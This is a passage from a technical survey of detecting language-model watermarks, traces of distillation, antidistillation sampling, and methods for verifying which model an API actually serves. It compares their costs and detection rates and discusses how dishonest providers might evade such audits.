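Comparing many marked answers can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in a single one. In the simplest version of Aaronson's method, the keyed numbers depend only on the key and recent tokens, so asking the same question again gives the same answer, even at a high temperature. In the five-token example, an observer would see B every time instead of in 24% of draws, and so couldn't estimate the model's probabilities by counting answers.

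*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) presents statistical tests for three families of watermark. To detect the green-list family, an observer repeatedly asks the model to choose from a few words, keeping the end of the prompt fixed and varying the text before it. The lists depend only on the last few tokens, so words on the green list get the same bonus each time. Changing the end of the prompt moves the bonus to other words. An unwatermarked model's preferences would not follow this pattern.

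Other schemes take their random numbers from a fixed list. If the list has only 256 starting points, one prompt can have at most 256 different answers, and an observer who collects thousands of answers will see the number of different ones level off. The third family records the contexts it has already used to avoid reusing the same numbers. The tests worked across seven watermarking schemes and five open models.

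These tests show whether a watermark exists, but they do not reveal the key needed to check whether a particular text carries it. Some schemes resist such tests. Aaronson says that Christ, Gunn and Zamir improved his method so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish marked from unmarked output.

### Traces in student models

A student model trained on marked text can learn the watermark. If the key favours "grey" over "overcast" after a particular sequence of words, it does so wherever that sequence appears, and the student picks up the preference. Sander and colleagues' *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this effect radioactivity and reports that a provider could tell with high confidence whether someone had fine-tuned a model on its marked text. Without a watermark, this was difficult in the most realistic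 conditions.

*TextSeal* (2026) describes one way to run the test. The provider gives the suspected student the marked training text and records which token the student considers most likely at each position. If these tokens have high keyed numbers more often than expected by chance, the student probably learned from marked text. The provider can run the test without logprobs, but only through an interface that continues any text the provider supplies.

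Marking text does not stop student models from learning from it. In the *TextSeal* experiment, all the students improved by 10 to 15 percentage points on the GSM8K mathematics test. Students trained on unmarked text scored 78.8%, the same as those trained on text marked with SynthID. Students scored 77.7% when the text was marked with Aaronson's method and 81.0% when it was marked with TextSeal.

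Studies disagree about how long the trace lasts. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that students lost a learned watermark after fine-tuning on normal text, and that low-distortion watermarks took many examples to learn. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) studied a different kind of copying, in which the student never sees the teacher's text and learns only from the scores the teacher gives the student's answers. The teacher's owner can alter these scores so that the student favours certain answer formats and solution strategies. This mark remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more. Preferences for formats and strategies may last longer than preferences between individual tokens, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

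A trace is also weaker evidence of deliberate copying than it may appear, because as companies mark more of their output, developers who collect web pages for training will pick up some marked text. A copyist could also train a model to imitate a rival's watermark, then publish harmful text that the rival's detector would attribute to the rival.

### Antidistillation sampling

Watermarks can at best reveal copying afterwards. Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change the sampler so that its text is bad training material in the first place. They present this as an alternative to hiding probabilities and reasoning. The sampler draws tokens in proportion to

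exp(zᵢ / T + λΔᵢ)

Here Δᵢ is an estimate of how much training on token i would increase a student's errors on some task, and λ sets how much this estimate affects which token is chosen. The first term, the usual logit divided by the temperature, makes text that the model would normally write more likely, and the second makes text that harms a student more likely.

The provider does not know which student a copyist will use, so it estimates Δᵢ with a smaller model of its own, the proxy student. It finds a small change to the proxy's parameters that would make the proxy worse at the task, then checks which tokens that change makes more likely. Training a student to produce those tokens should push its parameters in the same harmful direction.

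In the five-token example at a temperature of 1, suppose that λΔ is 1.5 for C and zero for the other tokens. C's probability rises from 9% to 30%. The same bonus would raise E's only from 0.4% to 1.9%, so very unlikely tokens usually stay rare. Doubling λ would raise C's probability to 66%, and the sampler would choose it more often than A and B combined. A larger λ does more damage to student models but also moves the answers further from the model's normal output.

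Savani and colleagues report that their method makes reasoning text much less effective for distillation while preserving the teacher's performance. Later researchers questioned whether accuracy alone is enough to measure the harm to users. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that the method often produces ungrammatical reasoning, with nonsense tokens and endless repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found reasoning that switched to another language after a question in English. The final answers could still be correct, so a test that scores only answers would miss these problems. The method also requires more computation, because the proxy has to process the text during generation.

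Obvious faults also help copyists, who already discard wrong or incomplete answers and could use a simple program to remove text that loops or changes language. They could then ask another model to rewrite the rest, which would replace many of the harmful token choices, though faulty reasoning steps might survive. *Hiding in Plain Sight* therefore alters the sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning and limits how noticeable the changes are. Student models trained on its altered text did worse than those trained on the original. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the finished reasoning instead of changing the sampler, and aims to keep the information for readers while making the text harder for a model to learn from.

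A copyist may not need to clean the text if they use reinforcement learning after training on it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained students on text from antidistillation sampling at three strengths, with λ between 0.03 and 0.18, and then gave them reinforcement learning. As the title indicates, the protection failed. This is plausible because a student that learns from its own correct attempts can lose bad habits it picked up from the teacher. The teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and the student 500 million, so the result may not carry over to the largest models. But the laboratories most able to copy those models are also the most likely to use reinforcement learning.

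## Checking which model is behind an interface

A customer who pays for a 70-billion-parameter model may be getting one that is cheaper to run. The provider could switch to a smaller model when traffic is heavy, or quantize the original, storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory. Some changes are accidental, such as a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from appearing and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that the bug went undetected for weeks.

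Asking the same question twice is not a useful check, because random sampling gives different answers even when the model hasn't changed. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much either. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could identify their family and developer but not reliably their size, and that a system prompt could usually make them identify as a different model. The team also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its 8-bit version, but their accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time.

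More reliable tests compare probability distributions. A customer can check whether a model has changed since last week by comparing its outputs with last week's, but they need a trusted copy or some other reference to check whether it is the advertised model.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from an interface and from a trusted copy of the model. For every pair of answers, they count the positions where both have the same token. If the two models are the same, answers should agree across the two sets about as often as they agree within each set. The test measures the difference:

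M = agreement within set 1 + agreement within set 2 − 2 × agreement between the sets

Suppose the answers are single tokens from the five-token example, and the provider has secretly set the temperature to 0.5 instead of 1. Two reference answers match 49.4% of the time, two of the provider's answers match 76.5% of the time, and one of each match 59.7% of the time. M is therefore about 0.07, whereas it would average zero if the distributions were identical.

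To decide whether M is too large to be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random many times and recalculate M for each split. If hardly any random split gives an M as large as the original, the distributions probably differ.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized or watermarked models and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some Llama models. When Cai and colleagues used the same test on small quantized models, it detected fewer than 20% of changes, often hardly more than its false-alarm rate.

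In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven failed, meaning that their outputs differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's services failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity may have used a different model, but a different sampling setting could also explain why its answers were less varied than the reference answers. All of Together AI's services passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded that company, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

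### Tracking logprobs

Logprobs make small changes much easier to detect. The method that Chauvin and colleagues call logprob tracking works as follows:

1. The customer sends the prompt "x" ten times, each time requesting one token of output and the top-K logprobs.
2. They do the same again later.
3. They average each token's logprob over the ten earlier responses and over the ten later ones. If a token is missing from a response, they use the lowest logprob in that response.
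4. They calculate the average absolute difference between the earlier and later averages.
5. They shuffle the 20 responses into random groups of ten to see how often chance gives an equally large difference.

The averaging is necessary because logprobs vary slightly from run to run. Suppose A's average logprob moves from −0.424 to −0.444 and B's from −1.424 to −1.384. The average difference is 0.03. If individual logprobs typically vary by 0.01, averages over ten responses vary by only about 0.003, so the change is easy to detect. An observer who saw only the sampled text would have to detect a fall in A's frequency from 65.4% to 64.1%. That difference would reach two standard errors only with about 11,000 answers from before the change and 11,000 from after it.

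Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to measure sensitivity. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The table gives results for five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

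| Method | Output it uses | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice test | Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Logprob tracking was at least 1,000 times cheaper than the alternatives. Its accuracy advantage over the multiple-choice test is less certain because the margins of error overlap, but the gap was large for some changes. Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, or the deletion of about one weight in 1,000. The multiple-choice test could detect deletions only when about one weight in 16 was removed, and model equality testing only when about half were. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small added matrices. In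 one model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

The team then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable. None affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if the average logprob difference exceeded 1, roughly a 2.7-fold change in probability. The live monitoring may therefore have missed changes as small as those in the benchmark.

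No provider confirmed a specific change. Nebius said it makes changes regularly but would not give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. An alarm can go off even if the model hasn't got worse. In one case, the token names changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

### Why near-ties reveal small changes

Most interfaces do not return logprobs, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only text, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost equally likely to come next.

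If only two tokens are plausible and the first leads by a logit gap of g, its probability at temperature T is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

A small change Δ in the gap changes P by about P(1 − P)Δ / T. At an exact tie, this equals Δ / (4T), which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token has a clear lead, P(1 − P) shrinks much faster than T, so the change in P approaches zero. The table shows the effect of increasing the gap by 0.01.

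| Gap between the top two logits | P at temperature 1 | P at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0.01 | 50%, then 50.25% | 50%, then 99.995% |
| 1, then 1.01 | 73.1%, then 73.3% | 100% both times |

At a temperature of exactly 0, rounding differences between runs determine which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs, so the same prompt sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. If a model update changes the gap between their scores by more than those rounding differences, one of the two tokens stops appearing.

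To find such prompts, B3IT sends many random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely tokens passes this test 75% of the time. The customer then samples five of the kept prompts 50 times each for reference, and three times each at every later check. Even if the model hasn't changed, in a quarter of checks an evenly tied prompt will give the same token all three times. All five prompts will do so in about one in 1,000 checks, which is why the method combines several prompts.

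On a version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached a detection score of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT scored 0.87 on models changed by a single fine-tuning step. It costs more than logprob tracking, but it doesn't require the provider to offer logprobs.

In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes. One of them was Together AI replacing a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a 14-billion-parameter one, which its public changelog confirmed. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one usable prompt. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because customers could not see the first token. It would also lose its main advantage on GPT-6 Astra, which does not let customers lower the temperature.

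### Signatures in the geometry of outputs

Logprob tracking and B3IT can show that a model has changed, but not that it was the right one to begin with. The shape of a model's outputs can help identify the model. One clue is the limited space its logits occupy, but an attacker can measure that space, as described earlier, and make up logprobs that fit it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a stricter constraint.

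Rescaling puts the hidden vectors on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into a many-dimensional ellipse. To check an output, a verifier reverses the last layer's calculation and tests whether the result lies on the original sphere. In two dimensions, suppose the sphere is a circle of radius 1 and the last layer multiplies the first number by 3. The output (1.8, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so it passes. The output (2, 1) becomes (0.67, 1), which has a length of about 1.2, so it fails.

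A verifier can identify the model from the logprobs at a single position in a text, without knowing the prompt. In tests on four open model families, the model that had produced the logprobs was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The method could also distinguish OLMo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

Forging the signature appears to require finding the ellipse. For a model of width d, this takes about d(d + 3) / 2 complete outputs. The time needed to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting the outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They extrapolated that the fitting would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, but warned against relying on that figure because they had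 timed only ellipses with up to 256 dimensions.

"Hard to forge" here means that nobody has published a fast method of forging, though one may exist. The claim also applies only to closed models, because anyone with the weights can calculate points on the ellipse. A cheat could avoid forgery by saving genuine outputs and rearranging them to support a different text. The verifier could use a prompt inverter to check whether the outputs fit the text that supposedly came before them.

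*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a signature that needs only the order of the tokens, not their probabilities. In the four-token model described earlier, token 1's logit is always the average of those of tokens 2 and 4, so token 1 must rank between them, and only eight of the 24 possible rankings can occur. A real model can produce such a small share of the possible rankings that a long ranking from one model is almost certainly impossible for any other. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the altered model could not produce any of the 100 full rankings that the researchers tested.

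Building a last layer to fit a given set of rankings is provably at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. The proof covers forging the layer itself, and it is unknown whether someone could fake individual rankings without the layer. The method also needs long rankings to distinguish closely related models. In one test, it needed the top 2,481 tokens to tell OLMo 3 8B from its instruction-trained version, but commercial interfaces return at most 20.

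### Re-running the model

Someone with a trusted copy of the model can also check individual answers by repeating the calculation. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a method called Token-DiFR. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so they get the same random number gᵢ for every token i. The sampler picks the token with the highest value of

zᵢ + T gᵢ

where zᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. This rule is mathematically equivalent to the one in Aaronson's watermark, so the example there can show how the check works. At a temperature of 1, those random numbers give B a total of 5.25 and A a total of 3.81. An honest provider should return B, and small rounding differences would not change that. If it returns A, the verifier records a deviation of 1.44. If it returns B, the deviation is zero.

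The verifier needs only one pass over the prompt and the finished text. Honest providers matched the verifier on more than 98% of tokens, but slightly altered models often matched on over 95%, so the verifier has to average the deviations over many tokens. About 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. Subtler changes took thousands, and the smallest were sometimes undetectable when the provider and verifier used different hardware.

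If the provider doesn't share its seed, the verifier can use the average logprob of the returned tokens, but detecting changes such as quantization then takes about five to ten times as many samples. A provider can also easily evade this test by adjusting a quantized model's temperature so that the average matches the original's. In an experiment with this adjustment, the test did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. For open-weight models, customers can avoid needing the seed by sending queries at a temperature of 0.

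Karvonen and colleagues also describe Activation-DiFR, in which the provider sends a compressed version of the model's internal vectors with each answer. This method detects 4-bit quantization from two tokens. It does not show that the provider sampled the text honestly, because a provider could write any text and then run the correct model over it. But the provider would still have to run the expensive model, which removes the main reason to cheat.

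Cryptographic proofs offer stronger guarantees but take much longer. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 44 minutes to produce a proof for a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can certify which model it is running, but providers would have to install it.

### Providers that try to pass the tests

| Check | Data from the interface | Access to weights | Provider's cooperation |
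|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | Trusted copy, or earlier answers instead | None |
| Logprob tracking | Top few logprobs | None | None beyond offering logprobs |
| B3IT | Text at a temperature near 0 | None | None |
| Ellipse signature | At least as many logprobs as the model's width | Last layer | Closed models: must share the last layer with the verifier |
| Token-DiFR | Text | Full copy | Must share the seed, except at temperature 0 |
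| Activation-DiFR | Text and compressed internal vectors | Full copy | Must produce and send the vectors |

A dishonest provider could recognise audit queries and send only those to the genuine model. Logprob tracking's hourly "x" and B3IT's repeated one-token prompts are easy to spot. Logprob tracking works about equally well with longer prompts, so an auditor could disguise the queries, but each new prompt needs reference responses from before the change. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test designed with such evasion in mind. The test takes one answer to each prompt from the interface and ranks it against about 100 from a trusted copy. If the models match, every rank is equally likely. With Token-DiFR, a customer can save ordinary answers and decide later which ones to check, so the provider cannot know in advance which queries to send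 to the genuine model.

Adding noise to logprobs makes tracking more expensive but does not stop it. If the values varied ten times as much, the customer would need 100 times as many responses, raising the annual cost from $0.14 to about $14. Noise that is fixed for each prompt would cancel out when the customer compared earlier and later averages. The ellipse check is more fragile, because noise moves even an honest provider's outputs off the ellipse.

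Sending only some requests to a cheaper model is a more serious problem for tests that compare whole distributions. If a fraction s of answers come from the substitute, the difference between the distributions is s times what it would be under full replacement. The model equality statistic depends on the square of that difference, so at s = 0.2 it falls to 4% of its full-replacement value.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a text-only test that estimates the share of answers that come from a substituted model. When a different model produced all the answers, the test raised an alarm 78% of the time but estimated the share at only 53% on average. It rarely reacted to a small temperature change in the genuine model, but switching that model between minimal and high reasoning effort set off an alarm 61% of the time. An alarm alone therefore cannot show that the provider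 has swapped the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates another test for both full replacement and mixed routing, using 16 models from ten families.

Checking answers individually works better than pooling them when a provider sends only some requests to a substitute model, because the genuine answers don't dilute the evidence from a substituted one. If a provider diverts 1% of requests at random, a customer who checks 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one from the substitute. Token-DiFR could identify that answer from a few hundred tokens if the change were as large as 4-bit quantization.
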